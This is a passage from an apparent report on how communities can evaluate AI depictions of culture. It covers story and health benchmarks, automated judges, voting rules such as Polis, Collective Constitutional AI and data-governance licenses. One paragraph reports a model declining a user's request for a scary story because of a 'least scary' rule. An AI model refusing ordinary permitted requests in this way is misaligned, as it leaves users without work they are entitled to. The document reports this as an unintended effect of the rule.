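Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar gap with a simpler task. They showed models a conversation containing hints about the user's country, like a purchase from the French shop Fnac, followed by a picture and a question about a measurement such as temperature. The answer should use the country's units, so Celsius for a French user and Fahrenheit for an American. With two hints, the best models named the country almost every time but used its units much less often. When the researchers told the models to work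 out the user's background before answering, the gap largely closed for the larger models but not for the smaller ones.

This supports the general idea that a model can have a fact and not use it. The parallel with stories is loose, though. Bhagat and colleagues' prompts named the town, so the models didn't have to infer the country, and in Miao and colleagues' experiment the gap narrowed for most models when users stated their country. A story also involves hundreds of small choices instead of one. *Same Lesson, Different Story* (2026) cites a closer parallel, research in which models wrote culturally inappropriate endings even though the prompt contained the cultural content.

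A direct test would be to ask each model to check its own story against local customs, then count how many of the marked passages it corrects. If it corrects most of them, a second draft would be an easy fix; otherwise, developers would have to supply the missing facts.

The results confirm that a good quiz score does not guarantee good stories. Gemini answered 86% of the English questions correctly, yet its stories averaged nearly four marked passages across all languages. Quizzes may still help developers compare models. Gemini and Llama, which did best on the quiz, also had the fewest marked passages, and Aya came last on both. But the comparison covers only six models, and the quiz was built from their own mistakes, so the match may be weaker elsewhere. A developer could reasonably use a quiz to rule out weak models, then have people read stories by the rest.

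### Health advice in three languages

Advice can suit a culture badly even when it doesn't depict anyone. The main risk is then to the user, who may act on the advice, rather than to a group that readers may misjudge. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which helped to run Samiksha, gives an example in *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit*. A woman writes in a mixture of Hindi and English that her husband sometimes hits her. She wants to be safe but does not want to send him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with the section of the law under which she can complain. The law is real, but the reply does not address her dilemma. A better answer, based on the experience of a helpline counselor, offers her a confidential number to call. Another explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her without jailing him.

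Hamna and colleagues built their health benchmark in three phases:

1. They interviewed representatives of five civil-society organizations about what people ask and what makes an answer good or bad. From these interviews they drew eight themes, such as maternal health and care of older relatives, and added a ninth for everything else.
2. Fifteen paid data workers, five for each language, wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. They also adapted English questions from a chatbot's records, but many of these depended on earlier parts of a conversation, and the researchers left them out of the scoring.
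3. Three models answered the 810 questions, and 23 native speakers scored the answers. Twelve of the 23 had also written questions.

The questions show why it helps to ask users, because some involve relatives, whom a medical exam would seldom include. One woman who had a Caesarean six years ago hopes for a normal delivery now that her family says it is time for another child. Another user had heard that women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. A third asked whether to obey the older women at home, who say to breastfeed straight after birth, or the hospital's doctors, who prevent it.

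However, the researchers' examples for each theme influenced some of the workers' questions. One example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites. Questions written for a task also tend to be less urgent than those people ask when they need help, so Hamna and colleagues recommend adding questions from chatbot records and online forums.

They wrote no model answers because many of the questions have more than one good answer. Instead, raters marked each reply "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on four dimensions: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. They also compared replies in pairs and recorded their reasons aloud.

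None of these dimensions mentions culture, although the organizations had asked for it. They wanted a chatbot to consider the user's family and social situation, to ask for missing details before answering, and to reassure people without giving orders. The researchers condensed this advice into four criteria that non-experts could apply to a single reply. A rater could still mark down an unsuitable reply as unhelpful, but a developer who saw only the score would not know why. The organizations also disagreed on some points. One favored reassurance even if it was slightly optimistic, while another put complete facts first.

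People rated Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, highest overall. Sarvam-M, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, came close behind, and Llama 3.1 came last. The ranking reflects how useful people found the advice, not whether it was medically safe. The raters said they found accuracy hard to judge.

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues later added the missing dimension in *Samiksha*, which extends the benchmark to more than 23,000 questions in 11 languages on health, law, education and finance. They consulted 14 organizations, compared 17 models and collected 150,000 human assessments. Their rubric, which they checked in workshops with experts, covers local and cultural knowledge and trustworthiness as well as language and content.

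### Automated judges of text

The automated judges in the health study were GPT-4o and Sarvam-M. Both gave nearly everything close to full marks, while people's scores varied about four times as much relative to the average score. The two judges' scores correlated moderately with each other (0.40) but barely with people's (0.13). Both judges and people rated Llama the weakest of the three models evaluated. In pairwise comparisons, people favored Qwen3, while GPT-4o favored Sarvam-M. Sarvam-M, as a judge, also favored Qwen3 over its own answers.

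Varied ratings aren't necessarily better, since random ratings would also vary. A correlation of 0.13 could mean that the judges missed what people noticed, or that people's ratings were inconsistent. People were more sensitive to missing information and subtle errors, which supports the first explanation at least in part. Measuring how closely two people agree when scoring the same replies would help distinguish between the two explanations.

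Ochieng and colleagues measured that agreement using newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. Five judges and the community members scored the illustrated stories from 0 to 100. In both columns of the table, 1 means perfect agreement.

| Community | Agreement among members | Correlation of judges with members |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa (Nigeria) | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Luo (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.82 to 0.89 |
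| Kikuyu (Kenya) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.50 to 0.64 |
| AmaXhosa (South Africa) | 0.60 to 0.63 | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| Xichangana (Mozambique) | 0.33 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

The judges' scores followed the Luo members' scores closely but the AmaXhosa members' hardly at all. Inconsistency among the members doesn't explain this difference, because the AmaXhosa members agreed with one another about as well as the Luo members did. A developer who tested a judge only on Luo stories would have had good reason to trust it, but would have been wrong to trust it on AmaXhosa stories.

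The judges' leniency also varied. Xichangana members gave their stories an average of 24.5, while the judges gave them between 60 and 69. These stories were in Portuguese, and one member complained that the grammar was typically Brazilian, which a judge could easily mistake for good Portuguese. For Kikuyu stories, two of the judges scored about 15 points too low. Each community had only about 40 stories, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a gap of 35 to 45 points is far too large to be due to chance.

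AI judges may not do best in English. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026), GPT-4o's ratings of stories' cultural relevance had an average correlation with human ratings of 0.4 for stories in English and 0.8 for stories in the local languages of Egypt, China and Indonesia.

Developers can improve a judge by adjusting it to human ratings. Bhat and colleagues report that their judges became more reliable after this adjustment but remained limited across languages. Each community needs its own test that measures both the correlation and the average difference between the judge's scores and human ratings.

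### Choosing between the two methods

The two studies gave people in India different parts of the work.

| | TALES | Samiksha (health study) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics | Researchers, guided by a theory of culture | Organizations suggested themes, and data workers wrote the questions |
| Who defined the categories | Researchers, from the comments of 24 people at one institution | Researchers, from interviews with five organizations |
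| Who scored | 108 annotators, one per story | 23 native speakers |
| What a developer receives | Marked passages with reasons | Ratings on four dimensions and a preferred reply |

The community did not have the final say over the categories in either study. Samiksha's users had more influence over what the models had to do, while TALES's annotators could say more precisely what was wrong.

An organizer concerned mainly with how a group appears, such as a publisher of children's books, should have readers mark passages and give their reasons. The marks show an editor what to change, and the reasons can become quiz questions for the next model. A clinic choosing a chatbot would do better to collect its patients' questions and have the patients compare the replies. It would also need doctors to check the facts, because patients can prefer a reassuring answer that is wrong.

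An organizer could afford a second reader for every story and so learn which objections are widely shared. Bhagat and colleagues paid 1,000 rupees for five stories, or 200 rupees per story, ten times what Hamna and colleagues paid for scoring one reply. Even at that rate, annotators' pay for all 540 stories came to only about $1,200, though training, recruitment and analysis would add to the cost.

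The methods also combine well. People from a community could write story requests they would really make and, as in Kiden and colleagues' procedure for images, write down what they expect before reading the stories. Two of them could then mark each story and list anything in their notes that it left out.

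## Combine judgments that conflict

People who judge the same picture or story often disagree, as participants in Johnson and colleagues' workshops did on a third of the images. Some disagreements end when people share what they know. For the rest, a developer who needs a single result can combine the judgments using one of several rules, but the same votes can produce different winners depending on the rule.

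### Disagreements about facts and about preferences

An Indian participant in Qadri and colleagues' workshops explained why pictures of Ganesh Chaturthi, a Hindu festival, were hard to judge. People in Mumbai celebrate on a massive scale, people in Bangalore less so, and some families mark the day quietly. A rater from Mumbai might therefore reject a picture of a small gathering that a rater from Bangalore would accept. The result of a vote would mostly depend on how many raters came from each city. Better criteria would name the place, and would allow either scene when a request mentions only "India".

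Raters can also disagree because they imagine different settings. One Pakistani participant expected women in a picture of a bazaar to wear traditional clothes, but not in every setting. If one rater imagines a bazaar and another an office, naming the setting in the prompt may be enough to resolve their disagreement.

The Pakistani participants' debate over flattering and realistic images was about preferences, so more facts would not have settled it.

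An organizer can separate the two kinds of disagreement by asking people to judge an image, exchange reasons, and then judge it again in private. If a new fact leads people to agree, the organizer can write that fact into the criteria. This might have settled part of the dispute over red tape on guide canes, with one criterion for deafblind people's canes and another for ordinary canes.

Discussion can help even when people still disagree afterwards. Qadri and colleagues found that it shaped what participants wanted from pictures, although not every discussion reached a consensus. One Sri Lankan participant expected that the group would "all have a more keen eye" next time.

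### One set of votes, two winners

Suppose a blindness organization in Kenya is choosing a picture for a campaign about work. Picture A shows a lawyer in a city office, and picture B shows a shopkeeper in a market town. Of the 100 members who vote, 80 live in cities and 20 in the countryside. Each member is allowed to approve both pictures.

| | City members (80) | Rural members (20) | Everyone (100) |
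|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 75 approve (94%) | 2 approve (10%) | 77% |
| Picture B | 56 approve (70%) | 14 approve (70%) | 70% |

The next table applies seven rules to this case.

| Rule | Result | What the rule favors |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins | The larger group |
| Dropping contested criteria | Both pictures pass | Whatever the image generator usually draws |
| One authorized voice | The lead chooses | Members whose views the lead knows and shares |
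| Separate scores by subgroup | No winner; the organization sees that A divides its members | Whoever makes the final choice |
| A chosen jury | A or B, depending on who has the seats | The groups that the organizer seats |
| Deliberation | Depends on the discussion | People with time and good arguments |
| Group-aware consensus | B wins | Options that every group can accept |

Majority vote gives everyone equal weight and is hard to improve on when the voters all have a similar stake. But the organizer's recruiting can decide the result. An organization that holds its meetings in Nairobi will get a large majority for picture A without anyone intending it.

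Dropping contested criteria, as Johnson and colleagues did, can favor one side even though it looks neutral. Members disagree about whether the picture should show city or country life, so the rubric omits the setting. If the generator draws an office whenever someone asks for a blind person at work, almost every picture that passes will resemble A, and neither the score nor the record will show that the rural members objected.

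Separate scores keep the most information, but they need enough people in each subgroup. If one rural member changes their mind, the rural score moves by five percentage points.

The jury rule comes from jury learning, a method Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. A model learns from many individual raters' past judgments and predicts how each of them would judge something new. The developer specifies who should sit on the jury, and the predicted votes of raters who fit that description decide the verdict. In the example, a jury of 12 with three rural seats would be expected to give picture A about 8.7 votes and B 8.4. With four rural seats, A's expected total drops to 7.9 and B wins. The developer must say openly whose votes count, which a majority vote of whoever signed up does not require. However, the model will predict a small community's votes poorly if few of its members have rated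 anything.

Deliberation asks people to give reasons and listen to one another before they decide. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion in such discussions to people selectively taking up well-reasoned arguments, which is a point in deliberation's favor. This selectivity may disadvantage someone who can only say that a picture has the wrong "vibe", even if that person is right. The Delphi technique, a cheaper version, lets people answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, which makes it harder for a confident speaker to dominate.

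Any of these rules can give more weight to votes that people feel strongly about. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes how one team in the program gave participants voting tokens to spread over many statements. A rural member who cared little about other questions could spend most of their tokens on picture B. Tokens help small groups with strong feelings, but they also reward people who exaggerate theirs.

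### Group-aware consensus

Polis is a website where people write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on one another's. Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber. Polis gives higher scores to statements that all the main opinion groups support, regardless of each group's size.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe the calculation. The software first places participants on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike are close together. It then divides them into between two and five groups. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement:

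*P* = (1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted. They also limit the power of tiny groups. If all 20 members of a group reject a statement, their estimate is 1/22, but if a group has only two members and both reject it, the estimate is 1/4. The group-aware consensus score is the product of the estimates for all the groups. If the city and rural members are the two groups, then

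Picture A: (76/82) × (3/22) ≈ 0.13

Picture B: (57/82) × (15/22) ≈ 0.47

Picture B scores much higher because the rule multiplies the estimates, so one low estimate brings down the whole score. This makes it hard for a large group to impose something that a smaller group dislikes.

That protection depends on how the software forms the groups. Polis groups people by how they vote, without needing to know who they are. If rural members vote like city members on most other questions, the software could easily put ten of them in each of two groups of 50. Both pictures would then have nearly even support across the groups, and A would win by about 0.58 to 0.48. A community that differs from everyone else on only a few matters, such as what a guide cane looks like, may never form a separate group. An evaluator who wants to protect a particular community should therefore ask people whether they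 belong to it and use those groups to calculate the score.

Polis also counts a "pass" as a vote that does not agree. If sighted people pass on a statement about cane handles because they know nothing about them, the statement's score drops just as it would if they had disagreed.

Polis tends to find agreement on practical matters. *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in 2018, when national politics had deeply divided the town. About 2,000 of its 65,000 residents took part and found common ground on subjects such as traffic and internet access. For an evaluator, this suggests that the criteria with the highest scores may be the least controversial ones, which are not always the ones a community cares about most.

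### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used this score in 2023 in the best-documented attempt to turn public votes into rules for an AI model. The models involved are now several generations old. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, which the survey company did not track. They excluded people who had not recently read about or discussed generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data.

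Participants cast 38,252 votes on rules for a chatbot and wrote 1,127 statements of their own. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and demands that training on written rules could not meet, which left 275. Using Polis, the researchers identified two opinion groups. They ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which scores a statement higher when both groups agree with it, and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in the constitution that Anthropic already used for its Claude models. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as 75 instructions.

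The lowest score that qualified was 0.723. With two groups, a rule could reach that score if about 85% of each group agreed with it (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). Even if everyone in one group agreed, at least 72% of the other group had to agree too. Neither picture in the Kenyan example would have come close to qualifying.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cautions that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority". This is only partly right, because a bare majority could not pass a rule, and neither opinion group could impose one that the other opposed. But the criticism applies to communities too small or scattered to form an opinion group. The majority in each group could outvote them, and they could not get a rule adopted without near-universal support.

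In the published constitutions, Anthropic's own version had four rules about avoiding harm or offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, and another against stereotypes. The public's version had none of these, though it did have rules in favor of accepting people of different races, religions and backgrounds, and against racism and bigotry. The researchers had included "The AI should be respectful of non-Western perspectives" among the 21 example statements they showed to voters, but it presumably fell below the threshold. Another example, that the AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities, probably did too.

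The public's constitution handled disability better than Anthropic's. It included a rule to prefer answers that are accessible to disabled people and understanding of them, and Anthropic's had no such rule. People in a national sample can therefore notice a group that a developer has neglected, but they may also drop protections for people in other countries, who had no vote.

To test the effect of the rules, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed about equally well in language and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased in all nine categories. The improvement was comparatively large for disability, which fits the new rule. This evidence is indirect because the researchers could not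 measure how closely a model followed its constitution.

People who approve a rule in the abstract may not foresee its effects. The public's constitution included an instruction to choose the response that is "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public's model declined, while the other model wrote one. Many of the people who voted for the rule might have wanted the story. The same rule could keep a model from telling the ghost stories that belong to a festival. A developer should show voters how a rule changes actual outputs before treating their approval as final.

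Anthropic has since published a new constitution for Claude and credits many contributors inside and outside the company.

### STELA

In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind held deliberative discussions with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States. Participants discussed text written by language models, so they could react to examples instead of inventing rules. The paper concludes that these discussions are valuable for drawing out norms that people hold but have not put into words.

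Identity was central to STELA's design, whereas Collective Constitutional AI treated its participants as one public and grouped them by how they voted. STELA therefore provides more information about what particular groups care about. Because it aimed to understand their priorities and concerns, it did not produce a model like the one Huang and colleagues trained on the public's rules. A developer who wanted to use its findings in a single model would still have to decide what to do when the groups disagreed. STELA's participants also discussed text and lived in one country, which limits how far its findings apply to pictures of cultures elsewhere.

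The two methods would work well together. Discussions within each community could supply the criteria, including those outsiders would miss, and a wider vote could show which ones other people accept, reject or don't understand.

### OpenAI's collective alignment work

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested the company's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how its models should behave, with the help of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the ranking. They also rated criteria for a good answer and could write their own criteria.

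OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI notes that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, which makes the agreement weaker evidence in the Spec's favor. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

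To turn the disagreements into new rules, researchers proposed some changes themselves. They also let an AI model propose changes and keep those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's news report *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the changes concerned political content. None of the main areas of disagreement was about how AI should depict a culture.

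The exercise handled conflict by focusing on preferences that participants shared. OpenAI acknowledges that some disagreements reflect cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and it left these to later research. It also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. In Arnstein's terms, this was consultation, though OpenAI went further than many developers by publishing the data and admitting that it had rejected some requests.

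*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon et al., 2026) turned the same participants' criteria into two versions of rubrics for 986 requests. The full version keeps about 15 criteria per request, including ones that contradict each other. The core version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per request.

For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion that the model should explain the relevant Islamic context and another that it should leave out moral or religious commentary unless the user wants it. The core version drops both but keeps a criterion that calls for simple analogies. The people who rated these criteria came from the study's general pool, so their ratings are a poor guide to what Senegalese readers would consider essential. Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their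 participants.

The full version gives individuals more influence when it combines ratings. Participants rated each criterion from −10 to 10. A criterion's weight in the score is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10, the same as a criterion that one person wrote and rated 10. This keeps unusual concerns, including eccentric ones, from being outweighed by sheer numbers.

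Hitzig and colleagues tested both versions on new answers with 982 people, some of whom had taken part before. When two answers had different scores, an individual preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. A developer who reported only the 75% figure would greatly overstate how well the rubric predicts what a given person wants.

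CoVal is a dataset for studying and comparing models, so it did not itself change the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it continues to invest in collective alignment.

### A minority within a minority

Critics can object that any combined score hides some people's judgments. Suppose that five of the 20 rural members in the Kenyan example are farmers, and all five reject picture B because it leaves out farming, while 14 of the other 15 approve it. The rural approval rate is still 70% and B's consensus score is still 0.47, so readers can't tell from either number that every farmer objected.

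Counting the farmers as a third group would reveal it and cut B's score to about 0.09. But the farmers may disagree among themselves, and an evaluator could keep dividing groups until each contained one person. Each added group also lowers the scores, because the rule multiplies by another number below 1. A statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so the same threshold is much harder to pass when there are more groups.

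A developer can publish the spread of judgments beside the combined score. Hitzig and colleagues point out that when preferences are split, any single score reflects a particular compromise, and they suggest reporting results for subgroups or under different weightings. Many of the teams in OpenAI's grant program published each statement with the share of participants who supported it. For picture B, the organization could report "70% overall, 0 of 5 farmers" and add the farmers' reason. This takes almost no extra work once the votes are in, and it gives the farmers something to cite when the next campaign begins.

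Publishing the spread has limits. The organization can count the farmers separately only if it asked members about their work. Small numbers are also unreliable. If 40% of all blind farmers approved of picture B, five chosen at random would all reject it about 8% of the time. And in a small organization, publishing a figure such as "0 of 5" reveals how five identifiable people voted. Publishing the reasons without the group's size, or pooling results from several workshops, would reduce that risk.

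The date should also appear beside the scores, because many of the grant teams found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A narrow win for one picture may not hold in a second vote, but a gap as wide as the one between city and rural members on picture A probably would.

The campaign may have room for only one picture, and the spread does not determine which one to use. An image service can usually show several. It could answer the same request with a lawyer, a shopkeeper and a farmer, much as one of the Pakistani participants proposed for pictures of women. Its evaluators would then need to ask members which mix of pictures they could accept, instead of which single picture to show.

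## Settle who owns the evaluation and who must act on it

Members of a blindness organization may agree on which pictures an image service should show, but the service has no duty to show them. The organization has the most bargaining power before the work begins, while it can still decline to take part. It loses most of that power once the developer has the photographs and ratings, so the two sides should agree on written terms at the start.

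### A model agreement

The clauses below would suit an organization of blind people that helps a developer evaluate pictures of guide canes. The numbers are illustrative.

| Subject | Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The organization owns its photo collection, its members' ratings and the rubric. Photographers and the people shown keep their own rights. | The developer ends the project, and blind people can't use their own criteria on a competitor's model. |
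| Reuse | The developer may use the material to test models. It needs separate written permission to train a model or to pass the material on. | Photographs that members gave for a test end up in the training data of a product they oppose. |
| Pay | The developer pays a stated fee for all work, including later revisions, and explains any difference between countries. | Members do the follow-up work for nothing, or discover that others earned many times more for the same hour. |
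| Withdrawal | Participants may withdraw photographs or ratings. The developer deletes them and, within 30 days, retrains any scorer that used them. | Someone who agreed to a school photograph at 18 can't get it removed at 30. |
| Publication | The organization may keep photographs, remarks and sensitive criteria private, and may withdraw its name. The developer may not suppress the overall scores. | The developer publishes only good results, or presents a critical partner as a satisfied one. |
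| Poor results | If fewer than 80% of 200 images pass, the developer has 60 days to correct the fault, restrict the feature or publish its reasons for doing neither. | The developer files the report and releases the model unchanged. |
| Revision | Both sides review the criteria every year and before each new image generator. | The rubric tests for mistakes that models no longer make. |

The photographer usually holds the copyright to a photograph, and the person in the picture has an interest in where it appears. An organization that collects donated photographs needs permission from both before it promises anything to a developer. Copyright law in many countries gives a bare list of ratings little protection, so the contract may be all that stops a developer from reusing them.

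Withdrawal can be hard to carry out, because deleting a photograph doesn't remove its influence on a model that has already learned from it. A developer can retrain a small scorer without the withdrawn ratings; training each of the Community Scorers took less than three and a half hours. Retraining a large image generator costs far more, and a developer is unlikely to do it for one photograph. The reuse clause therefore requires separate permission for training.

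The clause on poor results needs a large enough test, because a small one could easily pass a poor generator or fail a good one. If a generator's true pass rate is 80%, a test of 50 images will usually give a result between 69% and 91%, and a test of 200 between 74% and 86%.

A developer can sometimes correct a fault by filtering images instead of retraining the generator. How many images the service must generate depends on how often the generator succeeds. In the test of five generators with the guide-cane rubric, 20 of 50 images passed. At that rate, a service with a perfect filter would have to generate an average of 2.5 images for each one it showed. For the braille notetaker, four of 50 passed, which raises the average to 12.5. No images of the Kerala racing boat passed, so a filter would leave nothing to show.

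### Indigenous authority over data

The model agreement gives an organization only the powers that it can negotiate. Indigenous peoples start from a stronger position, since they claim authority over their data as a right. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, set out four principles, which an Indigenous-led workshop drafted in Botswana in 2018:

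- Collective benefit: Indigenous peoples can use the data themselves, and the data reflect their values and support their decisions.
- Authority to control: Indigenous peoples set the rules for governing their data, and take part in decisions about data that others hold.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data builds respectful relationships with the people it came from, and invests in their skills and languages.
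- Ethics: Indigenous peoples judge the benefits, harms and possible future uses by their own values.

These principles complement an earlier set called FAIR, under which researchers should make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. On its *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* page, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that FAIR and similar principles encourage data sharing while ignoring history and differences in power.

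Carroll and colleagues define Indigenous data to include stories, oral histories and clan knowledge, as well as data that governments and other institutions produce about Indigenous peoples. A company's scores for pictures of a Māori ceremony would therefore seem to be Indigenous data, even if no Māori person helped produce the scores.

The argument for Indigenous peoples' authority rests on their political status. Carroll and colleagues describe them as sovereign collectives with a right to govern themselves, which the United Nations affirmed in a 2007 declaration. A company may weigh stakeholders' interests against its own, but rights holders can say no. The CARE principles therefore aim to move beyond what Carroll and colleagues call "regulated consultation". A speaker at a United Nations meeting also named free, prior and informed consent among the principles that must guide AI. A people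 gives such consent without pressure, before the work begins and knowing what it involves, and must be able to refuse.

Most studies of cultural representation offer much less. They ask participants what they think, and the researchers or developers then decide what to do. In Google's survey in 13 countries, many people said they wanted some parts of their culture kept out of AI, but the survey gave them no way to keep anything out. Consultation is often all that research teams can honestly offer, because they don't control the model either.

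According to the UK Data Service's *CARE data principles* page, the principles' emphasis on benefit, ethics and control is relevant to research beyond Indigenous data. They are good guidance for a project on guide canes, but the political argument for them doesn't apply, because a blindness charity isn't a nation. The charity will usually have to obtain a right of refusal by contract.

### Te Hiku Media

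Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has put this kind of authority into legal terms. It has developed its own AI tools for the Māori language, including speech detection and a pronunciation app. Its chief executive told a business forum that "there is no artificial intelligence without Indigenous data" (Harley, 2025, *Teaching the machines to speak*).

The tools come under licenses based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Under the license for Papa Reo, Te Hiku's language-processing service, guardianship covers the data, the models derived from it and the tools built on both. If an evaluation followed the same rule, a community would control both its ratings and any scorer trained on them.

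Anyone who wants access to the service must sign a legally binding agreement. They may not use it for surveillance or tracking, to build collections of Māori text or speech, or to mine Māori data. Their intentions must also fit Māori customs and values. A company's lawyers could check the specific prohibitions fairly easily, but they would have to ask Te Hiku what fits its values. This makes the license less predictable for the company, but Te Hiku would have little authority as a guardian if it could never use its own judgment.

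A license of this kind binds only those who sign it, so it doesn't bind a company that copies recordings from the web. It also doesn't settle who should hold authority within a people. Taiuru, who writes about Māori data sovereignty, argues that discussions of the subject have typically ignored traditional Māori models of ownership in favor of European ones, and proposes five alternative licenses based on Te Hiku's original.

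### UNESCO's conclusions

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, addressed shared control in October 2026. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) summarizes the conclusions, which came from a meeting in New York the month before. They support data commons, in which communities set the conditions for accessing and using their linguistic and cultural data. Another conclusion is that Indigenous peoples should have decision-making power from the earliest stages of design, instead of merely being included.

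The conclusions do not bind developers. The practical follow-up is a six-month program of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led initiatives. AIthropology Lab points out that Microsoft helped convene the meeting, so a technology company took part alongside the communities that should set the terms for using their data. Microsoft's money and expertise may help the initiatives succeed, but a community that depends on a company's support will find it harder to refuse its requests.

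### The case for open release

Control has drawbacks, including for the community itself. If an organization keeps its guide-cane rubric private, outsiders can't check a developer's published score, and a blindness group in another country has to write its own rubric from scratch. A public rubric also puts pressure on companies that never signed an agreement, because a journalist can use it to test every image generator and publish the ranking.

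Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, make a related case for independent evaluation. They want companies to publish detailed results regularly and to stop threatening good-faith researchers with legal action. Some companies offer researchers access, but they can then choose who evaluates them.

Withholding material from training can also make depictions worse. According to an opinion article in the United Nations' magazine (2026), AI may reduce thousands of Indigenous communities to a few stereotypes if the training data represent them poorly. If a people withholds its own photographs, AI may base its depictions of them on what tourists have posted.

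Te Hiku replies that openness benefits those who already have resources. The Papa Reo license recognizes the importance of public tools and data, but notes that most Māori and other Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from them. Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* adds that by simply opening access, Māori would let themselves be "colonised digitally". This argument is strong for a speech archive, because a large company could turn it into a product long before the speakers could.

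The case for keeping material private is weaker for most criteria than for recordings. The rule that a guide cane has a straight handle reveals nothing private, and blind people gain when every developer applies it. But nobody can withdraw a recording of an elder after its release. For some ceremonies, even a written criterion might reveal too much. A reasonable default is to publish the rubric, the method and the overall scores, and leave the photographs and recordings under the community's control. Indigenous peoples should be free to set a stricter default.

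A community can also support evaluation without supplying training data. It could generate pictures with a developer's model, score them against photographs the developer never receives, and return only the results. The developer would learn what was wrong but would have to find other data to correct it.

### Beyond Bias

Gooey.AI, an AI tools company, and Goethe-Institut India, a German cultural institute, have tried to share governance in a project on image generation. More than 200 people have taken part in its workshops, according to the project's website, *Beyond Bias*. Participants helped shape a tool that lets artists and archives adapt an image generator to their own pictures and shows the financial cost and environmental impact of each run.

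Participants helped write Goethe-Institut's *Open Manifesto for a more inclusive AI*, which began with two roundtables for 24 institutions and a series of workshops in 2025. This gave them more influence than most consultations do. The manifesto rules out training without explicit permission, calls for a global fund to pay creators, and supports letting communities oversee AI systems, challenge them and obtain redress.

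The manifesto would be a useful starting point for a contract, but it doesn't establish who would hear a complaint, how quickly a developer must respond or what the remedy would be. Most of the 37 signatories come from arts, education and research organizations, and seven work for the two organizers.

The project also shows that consent and openness are hard to combine. The goals on Goethe-Institut's *Beyond Bias* page include making the adapted models public, so that anyone can make art in new styles, and helping to offer under-represented images to the makers of leading generators. The manifesto, however, rejects imitating a style without permission. The project can meet both aims if every artist agrees to every use, but an artist who joins a workshop may not want strangers to sell pictures in her style. For one demonstration, the team adapted a model to Mughal miniatures, whose painters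 died centuries ago, so it isn't obvious who could give permission. A paper about the project, also called *Beyond Bias*, examines these tensions over authorship, ownership and the extraction of culture.

### What obliges developers to act

AI companies made the main international promise on cultural evaluation, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Indian companies such as Sarvam AI, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026). The two commitments are to publish data on how people use AI and to strengthen evaluation across languages and cultures.

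India's technology ministry described the evaluation commitment as a joint effort to develop "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) reports that the commitment also allows companies "flexibility" in their methods. A company could therefore write all the criteria itself, find that its model did badly, and release the model anyway without breaking its promise.

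According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), the minister gave no timetable or measure of success when he presented the commitments. The Asia Group gives the next summit as the deadline for the usage data but sets no deadline for better evaluations. The group expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, an international reporting scheme.

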